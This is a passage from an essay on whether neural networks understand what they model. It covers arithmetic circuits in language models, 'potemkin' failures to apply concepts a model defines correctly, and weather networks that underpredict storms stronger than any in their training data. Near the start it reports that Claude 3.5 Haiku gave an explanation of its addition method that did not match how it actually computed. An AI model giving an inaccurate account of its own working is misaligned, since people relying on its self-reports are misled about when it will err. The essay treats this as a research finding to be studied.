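| Last digit | Add 6 and 9 to get 15, and carry the 1 | Look up that 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5 |
| Size | Add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9 tens | Estimate that the sum is near 92 |
| Order | Ones first, then tens | Both at once |

The researchers attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two abilities. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, nearly all of them written by people describing their own methods. Its ability to add came from training that adjusted its weights until its predictions were right, and nothing required the resulting method to match the one in the texts.

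The model's explanation correctly shows that the answer is 95, and a reader can use it to check the sum. But it is a poor guide to when the model will make mistakes. It describes carrying, which works for numbers of any length, but the model relies on estimates that work only for sizes it has learned to estimate. If its estimate is too high, the model might answer 105, rather than the 85 that a person gets by forgetting to carry.

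This example is a single sum from a 2025 study of one model, which had to answer in one word. When a model writes out its working before answering, each written step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use the written method for some or all of the calculation.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's false report of how it adds does not show that it fails to understand addition. Freeborn's conditions do not require a system to describe its method, and the model's own workings are a different target system from arithmetic. The model could understand how to add, and how schools teach addition, without understanding its own method.

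### A bag of heuristics or a helix

Two other groups studied addition in smaller models and came to different conclusions. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two Llama 3 models. These models treat each whole number up to a limit as one symbol, so they have to produce an answer such as 158 all at once.

To find the important components, the researchers ran a model on a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced the activity of one component with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. They counted a component as important if this made the original answer less likely or the other answer more likely. In the smaller Llama model, the components they found accounted for 96% of its performance. A few attention components copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, and feed-forward layers in the second half of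 the model produced the answer. About 200 units in each of those layers, or 1.5%, were enough to do this.

Most of these units respond to a simple pattern. For example, one raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction falls in that range, and others respond when the first number is even. Each unit adds a little to the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total. No single unit can determine that 226 − 68 is 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

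The researchers sorted 91% of the important units into types of heuristic and switched off one type at a time. Switching off a type lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and generally lowered it less on other problems. The drop was partial because several types contribute to every answer.

In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, more heuristics applied to the problems that the model got wrong than to those it got right, but in total they gave the correct answer slightly less support. Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia through training, starting from the earliest saved version that was good at arithmetic. Heuristics were already its main method at that point, and the final set developed gradually. The researchers found no switch from one method to another like the one in grokking.

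Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models use a version of the rotation algorithm instead. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the internal state for a number a depends largely on the quantities

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

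where T takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first quantity places the number on a line. Each cosine and sine place it on a circle that repeats after T numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and the researchers use the same word for the combination with four circles.

On the circle with a period of 10, each step is 36°. The number 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with a period of 100, each step is 3.6°. The two numbers are at 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. Small errors matter more on this circle, as they did with the modulus of 113. It can give the rough size of the sum while the period-10 circle gives the last digit, much like the two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

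To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it one sum and replaced the internal state for the first number with one rebuilt from the helix for a different number. This raised the score of the answer to the new sum by 7.21. Using the model's real state for the new number raised it by 8.34, while a polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no real effect, so the fitting procedure probably did not create the match.

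GPT-J first moves the helices for the two numbers to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model builds the helix for the sum with the trigonometric identities of the rotation algorithm, but they could not isolate that step. Their evidence is weakest for Llama 3.1 8B, the model that adds best, because the helix for the sum had less effect there.

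### Where the three studies agree

All three studies found that models work out several partial facts about a sum, such as its size or its last digit, and then combine them. None found a stored table of complete sums. The studies differ on whether the parts belong to a single algorithm. The choice of models can't fully explain this difference, because Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

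Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the same units. A unit that responds when a sum ends in 5 looks like a separate heuristic if we study it alone, but it could be responding to a position on the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that removing the helix from GPT-J's internal states harmed addition about as much as removing those states entirely. This is strong evidence that the heuristics for addition draw on a shared representation of numbers.

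A trigonometric rule could turn two helices into a third, but so could many units that each handle a few cases, so the helix is not evidence of a single algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues, who studied all four basic operations, regard periodic features of this kind as only part of the mechanism. The helix was also less successful outside addition and subtraction, doing worse than a general-purpose summary of the same internal states when the model had to divide by 5 or multiply by 1.5.

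Both groups warn that their results may not apply to models that split numbers into single digits. Those models have to combine the digits, and a method closer to the one taught in schools might suit them better.

Either method can give a model some understanding of addition by Freeborn's definition, because both derive answers from regularities in the numbers. The method matters more for how far that understanding extends. A general rule should work wherever the model represents the numbers accurately, while a bag of heuristics may fail in cases that nobody can predict from the model's other answers.

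### Sound methods alongside shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz think this mixture is typical. Large models have room for many mechanisms, and training does not force them to discard a poor one once they have learned a better one. The mechanisms run in parallel, and the output depends on their combined effect.

A model can therefore have a correct mechanism and still give wrong answers. Researchers studying logical arguments found a circuit that correctly follows an argument's form, but other mechanisms that respond to its content can outweigh it. A model readily accepts the argument that all apples are edible fruits, all edible fruits are fruits, and therefore all apples are fruits. It is less likely to accept an equally valid argument that concludes that some apples are institutions.

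Merullo and colleagues separated some of these mechanisms by measuring how sharply a model's average error rises when its weights change slightly. Changing weights that matter for many kinds of input raises the error sharply, while changing weights that matter for only a few hardly affects it. Removing the second kind suppressed word-for-word recitation and made the model worse at answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved its logical reasoning.

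Beckmann and Queloz conclude that success alone cannot show whether a model relies on a principle or on many shortcuts. People use shortcuts too, but they can notice a conflict and override the shortcut. Beckmann and Queloz see little sign of such central control in language models. Their conclusion applies best to tests with familiar content, where the principle and the shortcuts point to the same answer. The argument about apples and institutions can distinguish the two because only the argument's form supports its conclusion.

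### Why exams work for people

Claude 3.5 Haiku added correctly and then described a method it had not used. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) studies the reverse problem, in which a model explains a concept correctly and then fails to apply it. The problem is named after Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them.

They began by asking why a short exam can test a person's understanding when it covers only a tiny share of the possible questions. They answered that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake in every haiku. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the common misunderstandings.

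Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as definitions and examples. An interpretation f gives each text the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every f in F_h,

f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S implies f = f\*

and no question in S is superfluous. In other words, a person who gets all the questions in S right must have the correct interpretation.

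Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways: as a poem with the correct syllable pattern, as one with a 5-8-5 pattern, or as any poem with three lines. If we show them a 5-8-5 poem about a car park and ask whether it is a haiku, only people with the correct interpretation will say no, so this one question is a keystone. But a language model that calls any short poem about nature a haiku will also say no, because the poem is about a car park. It will then reject a correct haiku about traffic for the same reason. Mancoridis and colleagues call each error of this kind a potemkin.

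They show that a keystone is a valid test of language models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models might have, is the same as F_h. A slightly weaker condition would be enough: every misunderstanding possible for a model is also possible for a person. Chen and colleagues are cautious about GPT-4's bar exam score for the same reason.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They chose 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven language models to define each concept and then gave them three tasks:

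- **Classification.** The model decides whether an example fits the concept. The examples included poems from recent competitions, games that economics students had devised, and posts from an online forum that behavioural scientists had labelled.
- **Generation.** The model produces an example that meets certain constraints, such as a game with a given number of players in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy.
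- **Editing.** The model changes an example so that it does or doesn't fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table gives the potemkin rate, which measures how often a model failed on a concept it had defined correctly.

| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
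| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The classification figures are double the actual error rates. The researchers doubled them so that 1 would correspond to guessing, which is wrong half the time. An overall figure of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 27% of the examples. The other two columns are ordinary error rates.

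In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme, as do the second and fourth. When it had to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that did not rhyme. When asked about the result, it correctly said that the words did not rhyme.

### How much the failures show

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates describe that generation, not the much stronger models released since. The figures for individual models are also imprecise because each model generated only 32 examples, one per concept. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.23 and GPT-4o's 0.38 could easily be due to chance.

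A bigger problem is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the same tasks. They give examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, and the rhyming case is convincing. But people can often recite a definition before they can apply it. Someone who can define a bias, for example, may still find it hard to judge whether a forum post shows it. Without a human comparison, the overall rates cannot show that the models' misunderstandings differ from ours.

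The researchers accept that a definition alone may be too weak a keystone. In a further analysis, they also required a model to classify some examples correctly, then tested it on ten more. Adding questions to the keystone improved the results only modestly. However, the test is demanding, because a model that is right 95% of the time would get all ten questions right only about 60% of the time.

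Some failures may come from the models' input. Rhyme and syllables are properties of sound, and a model trained on text has to infer them from spelling and from what people write about pronunciation. It could have the right concept of rhyme and still be wrong about whether two words rhyme. Limited input can't explain the failures in game theory, where the games are written down in full.

#### Whether the models contradict themselves

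A model that misapplies a concept may have a consistent but wrong interpretation, or it may have no stable interpretation. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an example of that concept. On a scale where 0 means no contradictions and 1 means as many as guessing would produce, the average score was 0.22.

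GPT-4o scored 0.64 for incoherence, which means it contradicted itself in about a third of cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.04, yet its potemkin rates were 0.47 for classification and 0.52 for editing. Mancoridis and colleagues describe internal incoherence as a general cause of potemkins. That fits GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-R1's mistakes seem to have been mostly consistent. They could be easier to predict, because a consistent misunderstanding should produce similar errors each time, as it does in people.

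#### From definitions to benchmarks

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins invalidate existing benchmarks as measures of understanding. Their first experiment does not quite support this, because it shows only that giving a correct definition is a poor test of understanding. An exam usually has many questions, including some that ask candidates to apply what they know.

Their second experiment is more relevant because it starts from exam questions. After a model answered a question from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions, the researchers had it write five related questions, answer them, and then grade each answer. They also had it write and grade slightly wrong answers, to check that it didn't simply approve everything. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified second cousins, then wrote and answered a related question about cousins, but graded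 its own answer as wrong.

The average potemkin rate was 0.62. This figure is also doubled, so the model's grade differed from the expected one in about 31% of cases. The researchers call the rate a lower bound because when a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, and the method misses every case in which the model accepts a wrong answer. This argument is sound for a lower bound on errors, but the doubled figure is not a lower bound on the share of wrong answers. An error also does not always mean that the model misunderstands the concept, since it may have misread the question or miscalculated.

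The result shows that these models often failed on questions closely related to ones they had just answered correctly. As Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge, a benchmark score can still predict how a model will do on more questions from the same source. But it is a much weaker guide to whether the model can use the concepts in other kinds of tasks.

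## Weather forecasts beyond the training record, and when to trust a model

Test scores can be just as misleading for weather networks, and more is at stake because people may use a forecast to decide whether to evacuate. Here the target system is the atmosphere, and the property is the strength of a tropical cyclone (a hurricane or typhoon). Researchers usually judge a network by its average error on ordinary days, but the strongest cyclones are so rare that the network's training data may not include any like them.

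Traditional forecasts come from physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion of the air. FourCastNet, one of the first successful neural networks for weather forecasting, takes 20 weather variables at points across the globe and predicts their values six hours later without using such equations. It then uses its output as the next input. It learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

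### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether FourCastNet could forecast storms stronger than any it had trained on. A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but missing from the record. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at sea level, in hectopascals (hPa), which is lower in stronger storms. Then they prepared five sets of global snapshots from 1979 to 2015:

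| Training set | Snapshots removed |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No strong storms | All those with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the total |
| Random | The same number, chosen at random from snapshots without strong storms |
| No strong Pacific storms | Those with such a pressure in the tropical western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic storms | Those with such a pressure in the tropical North Atlantic |

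The limit of 988 hPa is roughly Category 3 on the five-point hurricane scale. The random set is a control to check whether a smaller training set is harmful by itself. The researchers trained five networks on each set from different random starting weights, 25 in all. They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018–2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, roughly Category 5, and ran each forecast from 51 slightly different sets of starting weather conditions.

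The networks trained on the full and random sets forecast these storms fairly well, though they tended to underestimate their strength. The networks trained without strong storms did badly. When a forecast started a day before the storm passed 988 hPa, they predicted some strengthening at first, but the strengthening slowed sharply near that limit and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started a day after the storm passed the limit, they predicted that it would weaken.

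Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a single day in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from the full and random networks had Lee reaching Category 5. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms had it weakening at first, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for the whole five days. Anyone relying on those forecasts would have prepared for a much weaker hurricane, and nothing in the output would have warned them of the error.

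Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. All three kinds of network scored similarly on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 storms. The networks trained without strong storms even predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the full networks, because a storm's path depends largely on the winds around it, which are not unusual.

### Strong storms in another ocean

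The researchers had left many storms from outside the tropics in the training data, and these often have pressures below 988 hPa, so the networks did not fail simply because such low pressures were new to them. But storms outside the tropics get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. The relation between pressure and wind also differs, since very low pressure goes with strong winds in the tropics but often occurs with light winds elsewhere.

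Strong tropical storms in another ocean did help. The networks trained without strong storms in one ocean predicted that all the test storms there would strengthen, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, the networks trained without strong Pacific storms did about as well as the full networks. The benefit from another ocean was somewhat surprising, because the inputs contain clues to location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

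These results suggest that FourCastNet can learn how strong tropical cyclones develop in a way that applies to more than one place, but it did not learn this from weak storms. The evidence is unusually good because Sun and colleagues trained every network from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. They tested only one network design and one kind of extreme weather, although they expect other networks with similar training to have the same limitation.

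### Records, rain and sudden turns

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared several weather networks with HRES, the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They counted a value on land as a record if it went beyond every value in the training data for that place and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The networks were mostly more accurate than HRES across the whole year, but HRES was more accurate on records at nearly all forecast lengths. The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the old record were a soft limit on their predictions.

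Checking forecasts only when an extreme event has happened can reward a forecaster who always predicts disaster. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared cases in which both HRES and GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, had predicted a record. HRES still did better. But the networks may have fallen short partly because their training minimised the average squared error. When the outcome is uncertain, such training favours predicting the average of the possible outcomes, which is too mild when the extreme one occurs.

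Networks can sometimes predict a local record well. In April 2024, Dubai and its surroundings received an average of 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, nearly twice the previous maximum of 33. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) report that the networks GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. They say a network could do this either by extrapolating from weaker rain in Dubai or by using what it had learned from heavier rain in similar storms elsewhere, which they call translocation.

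To find out which, they fine-tuned GraphCast on data in which they had capped the rain from similar storms outside Dubai at 30 millimetres. The new forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 millimetres, but still had the right pattern of winds and pressure. Sun and colleagues conclude that GraphCast had relied on translocation. The result is evidence against a separate rule for Dubai. However, fine-tuning taught the network a new upper limit, and because GraphCast applies the same weights everywhere, that limit could have spread to Dubai however the network had first learned to predict heavy rain. Removing the storms before training, as in the cyclone experiment, would be a better test, but retraining a network of this size takes a great deal of computing.

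A model can also fail on a storm even when its training data includes a similar one from elsewhere. GraphCast's training data included a storm of the same kind that produced 126 millimetres, but the model predicted only 30–60 for five later storms that each produced more than 90. Some of this error comes from smoothing rather than from the storms being unfamiliar. A third network, FuXi, predicted about 25 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead but 44 one day ahead, because its longer forecasts lose fine detail.

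A storm's unusual behaviour can matter as much as unusual strength in judging whether to trust a model's forecast. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the network Pangu-Weather predicted storm paths better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare storms that turn suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

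Newer networks have reduced some of these weaknesses. Many of them produce a range of possible forecasts instead of a single average. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that one such network, FGN, predicted the locations of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than the European Centre's physics-based forecasts did, but still made peak winds too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a network that also learned from a database of cyclones, and its developers report that it forecast storm strength better than a specialised regional model did. So neural networks don't inevitably make storms too weak. But neither study removed strong storms from the training data, so neither shows how these networks would handle a storm stronger than any they had seen.

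### Whether the networks respect physical relations

A network that had learned how storms work might be expected to keep wind and pressure in the right relation. In a tropical cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, this relation is approximately

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where r is the distance from the centre, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, V is the speed of the wind around the centre, g is the acceleration due to gravity and f depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. The left side is the inward push from the difference in pressure. The right side is the outward effect of moving in a circle on a rotating Earth. For a wind of 50 metres per second 100 kilometres from the centre, at a latitude of 20°, the surface has to rise by about 2.8 metres for every kilometre away from the centre.

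In the 2025 experiment, Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre. The networks trained on the full data followed it no better than those trained without strong storms, but they forecast the storms much better, so the missing balance doesn't explain the failure on unseen storms. A network can therefore predict a storm's pressure usefully while getting the relation between pressure and wind wrong.

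FGN reproduces other physical relations better. Chalumeau and colleagues ranked storms by wind and by pressure and found a correlation of −0.83 between the two rankings for FGN, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. FGN came this close even though its training scored each variable separately and never directly rewarded realistic combinations. But the correlation shows only that stronger winds go with lower pressures, not that the wind is right for a given pressure. They also warn that it does not establish what mechanism the network learned.

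On large scales, the force from pressure differences and the effect of the Earth's rotation nearly cancel, so the wind blows roughly along lines of equal pressure. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) reports that GraphCast and two other networks maintain this balance about as well as ERA5 does once the data are smoothed to the same level of detail. The balance was already present in forecasts decoded from the networks' earliest layers. According to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), even networks that break other balances tend to preserve the relation between pressure and the weight of the air above, probably because it is built into the vertical structure of the ERA5 data. The paper also notes that a perfect score on such tests would be unrealistic because the real atmosphere constantly departs from these balances.

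A network can reproduce relations found in its training data without using them to make predictions. A better test is to change one variable and see how the others respond, much like changing the encoded board in Othello-GPT. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) did this with four networks, supplying perfect values for temperature, wind or pressure partway through a 60-day forecast and checking whether predictions of the other variables improved. Two networks spread the correction sensibly, even in the tropics, but the study found that others need more development before scientists can rely on them for this. Evidence that one weather network uses a physical relation is therefore weak evidence that another does.

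### Interpolation and extrapolation

Critics often say that neural networks only interpolate between their training examples and cannot extrapolate beyond them. Freeborn regards this as a proxy for the argument about understanding. A common definition uses the convex hull of the training data, which contains every weighted average of the training examples:

x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ

where the weights λ are never negative and add up to 1. A new case inside the hull calls for interpolation, and one outside it calls for extrapolation. In two dimensions, the hull is the shape that a rubber band makes when stretched around all the points.

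A case can be outside the hull even if each of its values is familiar. During the Dubai storm, the northward wind and the humidity were both high for the region but within the range of the training data. Their combination, which carried an unusual amount of moisture north, had no precedent there.

Zhang and colleagues cite Balestriero and colleagues' 2021 argument that new cases very probably lie outside the hull when the data have many dimensions. A case lies outside if even one value goes beyond its previous range. If the climate were stable, the chance that a particular value would do so after n training snapshots would be roughly 2/(n + 1). FourCastNet's training data contain about 54,000 snapshots, so the chance is about 1 in 27,000. But each snapshot contains about 21 million numbers, so we should expect nearly 800 of them to be outside their previous range. Records were also common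 in 2020, with an average of more than 200 monthly heat records at each moment that Zhang and colleagues examined.

By this definition, nearly all weather forecasting is extrapolation. Since the networks forecast ordinary weather well, being outside the hull can't explain their failures.

The usual reply is that interpolation should be judged within the lower-dimensional set on which the data lie. The 21 million numbers do not vary freely, because neighbouring places have similar temperatures and winds depend on pressure. Suppose all the training examples are points on a circle. Their hull is a polygon inside the circle, so any new point on the circle is outside the hull. But the new point is still between two training examples along the circle, and a model that has learned the circle can interpolate by angle.

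In the Dubai study, Sun and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain translocation. If GraphCast has similar internal states for similar storms in different regions, then its internal state for a storm new to Dubai may lie between its states for familiar storms. They call this speculation and have not examined the internal states to check it.

This reply is risky because we can call any success interpolation after the fact, by choosing a description in which the new case lies between old ones. The cyclone experiment helps because it shows which differences from the training data affected FourCastNet's forecasts. The model had only moderate difficulty with storms in a new ocean. It failed on tropical storms stronger than any in its training data, even though that data included similar pressures in a different kind of storm.

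A simple network illustrates why strength can be an obstacle. Freeborn explains that many networks compute a function made of flat pieces joined together, which can closely follow a curve wherever there are training data. Suppose such a network learns how far an object falls using examples of up to three seconds, and beyond that continues in a straight line at the same slope. It will predict about 132 metres for six seconds, whereas EQUATION gives 176. In the cyclone test, FourCastNet pulled strong storms back towards strengths it had been trained on, rather than even continuing the trend.

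### Shortcuts

A network can also fail on new cases because it relied on a shortcut, like the network that told cows from camels by the ground they stood on. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used the term for rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. The rule that tropical pressure never falls below 988 hPa would be such a shortcut, as it was true of one training set only because the researchers had deleted every exception.

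In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The images of infected and uninfected patients had largely come from different sources, so anything that revealed the source also helped to predict the diagnosis. The networks did very well on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from other hospitals. The researchers examined which parts of an image affected the answer and found that the networks responded to features outside the lungs, such as text markers that radiographers add.

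Researchers can still look for shortcuts by testing on data from elsewhere and by finding out what the network responds to, but the weather studies show how both methods can fall short. Testing on data from later years did not reveal FourCastNet's problem until the researchers looked separately at the strongest storms. Comparing several networks may not help either, because Zhang and colleagues found that different networks tend to make errors on the same records.

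Maps of which inputs affect an output can also mislead. Sun and colleagues' map for GraphCast's forecast of rain in Dubai showed some influence from all over the world, in a pattern that followed the network's grid. They note that this shows what the network can use, not what it learned from, so they then changed the training data.

The robustness test has a similar limitation, since the tester has to choose which features to vary. Finding a sound mechanism doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because a network can contain both, as the language models did. Researchers can therefore often confirm a shortcut they already suspect, but they have no reliable way to show that a large network has none.

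### Whether a good track record is enough

On one view, a good track record is reason enough to trust a model, because people who use a forecast mainly want it to be right. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because it reliably relieved pain. Weather forecasting suits this view, since anyone can check a forecast within days and a network soon has a record of thousands. Evidence about how a network works is harder to get and easier to misread. For example, a rule against networks that break the balance between wind and pressure would have excluded the full version of FourCastNet, which forecast strong storms fairly well.

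The opposing view is that a track record justifies relying on a model only in cases like those in the record. To rely on it in a new kind of case, we need reason to think it tracks a regularity that still holds there. The cyclone experiment is strong evidence for this view. The networks trained with and without strong storms had similar records on ordinary weather, so anyone judging by those records would have trusted them equally as Hurricane Lee approached.

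Someone who thinks reliability is enough can reply that this person looked at the wrong record. A model is always reliable at something in particular, and a separate score for Category 5 storms would have revealed the weaker networks. This reply works when there have been enough such storms to calculate a score. But there is no score for a storm stronger than any on record, so we have to judge the model by the past cases most like it, and which cases those are depends on what the model tracks. If we went by pressure alone, we might group Hurricane Lee with storms outside the tropics, which all the networks had seen plenty of, and trust the wrong forecast.

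Waiting for a record to build up can also be harmful. Chen and colleagues point out that people often discover an AI system's limitations only after serious failures, such as errors in healthcare or legal decisions.

The second view is therefore more convincing for unprecedented cases, while a track record is usually enough for ordinary ones. This view also explains why physics-based models deserve some extra trust in extreme weather, since the equations for moving air apply to strong storms as well as weak ones. Results from HRES partly support this. Its errors on cold records stayed nearly constant regardless of how far the old record was exceeded, although it slightly underestimated the largest heat and wind records. Zhang and colleagues recommend running both kinds of model in parallel.

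But evidence that a model tracks a regularity can't replace a record of accurate predictions. The taxi network trained on random walks had a good internal map and still failed on long rides. The evidence also has to concern the right property, because a network that tracks a storm's path may not track its strength.

### What people can understand by using a model

Whether a network understands the atmosphere is a separate question from whether people can use the network to understand the atmosphere better. Many philosophers have thought that people can learn little from a model they do not understand. If they are right, this would be a serious problem for neural networks.

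Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that our understanding is limited mainly by link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to its target, rather than by the model's opacity. She illustrates this with a model that the economist Thomas Schelling devised to study segregation in cities. Two types of coin stand for people of different races, and the squares of a checkerboard stand for homes. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other type, the coin moves to the nearest empty square. After enough moves, the board becomes segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where a large majority of its neighbours are of the other type.

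The model shows how segregation could arise from mild individual preferences. It doesn't explain why any actual city is segregated unless there is evidence that such preferences affect where people live. Researchers looked for such evidence years later and found limited support. Sullivan points out that this evidence made the model more informative about cities without changing how the model works. Someone could also run the model on a computer and learn just as much from it without knowing how the program was written.

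Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, accepts that networks can contribute to understanding but thinks this is harder than Sullivan suggests. He considers scientists who learn from a network that something is the case, such as that there will be a thunderstorm tomorrow, and asks whether they thereby understand why. He sets out five conditions:

- They have an explanation, such as an argument from a law of nature or a cause, without irrelevant information.
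- The explanation is correct, at least in its central respects.
- They accept it.
- They can use it to draw inferences, for example about what would happen if conditions were slightly different.
- They have good reason to accept it.

The network has to contain an explanation to provide this understanding. Beisbart's main objection is that scientists usually don't know whether it does. However accurate the forecast is, they can't accept or use an explanation they haven't identified.

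This is a strong objection when all the scientists have is a forecast. It also reveals an important difference between Schelling's model and most neural networks. Everyone knows the rule that Schelling's coins follow, even when the details of the program are hidden, but in most neural networks the rule itself is hidden, so nobody knows which relation to look for in the target. Still, Sullivan is right that scientists don't need to know everything about a model. Researchers explained how a network does modular addition by finding the rotation algorithm, without explaining each weight separately. To explain something with a network, scientists need to know which relation the network relies on and have evidence that the same relation holds in the target.

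Beisbart also allows that scientists can use a network as one tool in a wider investigation, even if they can't identify an explanation in it. For example, the cyclone network trained on a storm database predicted storm strength well from data much coarser than regional models use. This suggests that large-scale weather contains more information about a storm's strength than scientists had recognised. They can learn this from the network's inputs and results without knowing how it works inside.

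Whether a model understands its target system is therefore a separate question from whether people understand that system better by using the model. Schelling's coins understand nothing about cities, but people have learned about cities from them. A weather network might meet Freeborn's conditions for understanding some property of the atmosphere without anyone learning why the weather behaves as it does. Beisbart is concerned only with what people understand, and he treats networks as tools.

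Link uncertainty matters most when researchers use a network to draw a conclusion about the world. The researchers who corrected one variable during a 60-day forecast say their results confirm a 1969 prediction about how such corrections spread in the tropics. Two networks behaved as predicted, but this is evidence about the atmosphere only if corrections spread through those networks for the same physical reasons. Comparing the networks' corrected forecasts with independent observations from the tropics would help establish that link.

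## What the cases share, and why understanding is often partial

The table applies Freeborn's four conditions to one property from each of the six cases. The taxi row covers the network trained on random walks, the orbit row covers the transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, and the weather row covers FourCastNet.

| Case and property | Adequate model | Tracking without memorising | Bridge principles | Derivation | Where the evidence runs out |
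|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition: the correct remainder | Near-perfect on withheld pairs | The rule is far shorter than the table of answers | One fixed symbol per number | Removing the rule's frequencies harms the answers | Only one modulus per network; researchers dispute details of the algorithm |
| Othello: which moves are legal | Top prediction illegal about once in 10,000 moves | Success on openings withheld from training | One fixed symbol per tile | Predicted moves change correctly with the encoded board | Opponents who look for mistakes |
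| Taxi routes: which intersections the streets connect | Nearly all ordinary routes are legal | Success on new pairs of places and after many detours | Fixed symbols for intersections and turns | Swapping one encoded intersection for another usually changes the turn as expected | Long rides, on which the network can lose its place |
| Orbits: the force on a planet | Poor predictions of force after fine-tuning | A probe finds approximate information about the force | No output stands for the force | None | Whether the network uses the information |
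| Language models: the sum of two numbers | 77–98% correct for numbers below 100 | Partial facts, such as the last digit, and no sign of a stored table of complete sums | Fixed rules for splitting text into symbols | Changing the encoded numbers changes the answer | Whether the parts form one algorithm |
| Weather: the strength of a tropical cyclone | Fairly good on strong storms after training on others | Some benefit from strong storms in another ocean, but little from weak storms | Fixed weather variables at fixed points | The network forecasts the pressure itself | Storms stronger than any in training; which internal states matter |

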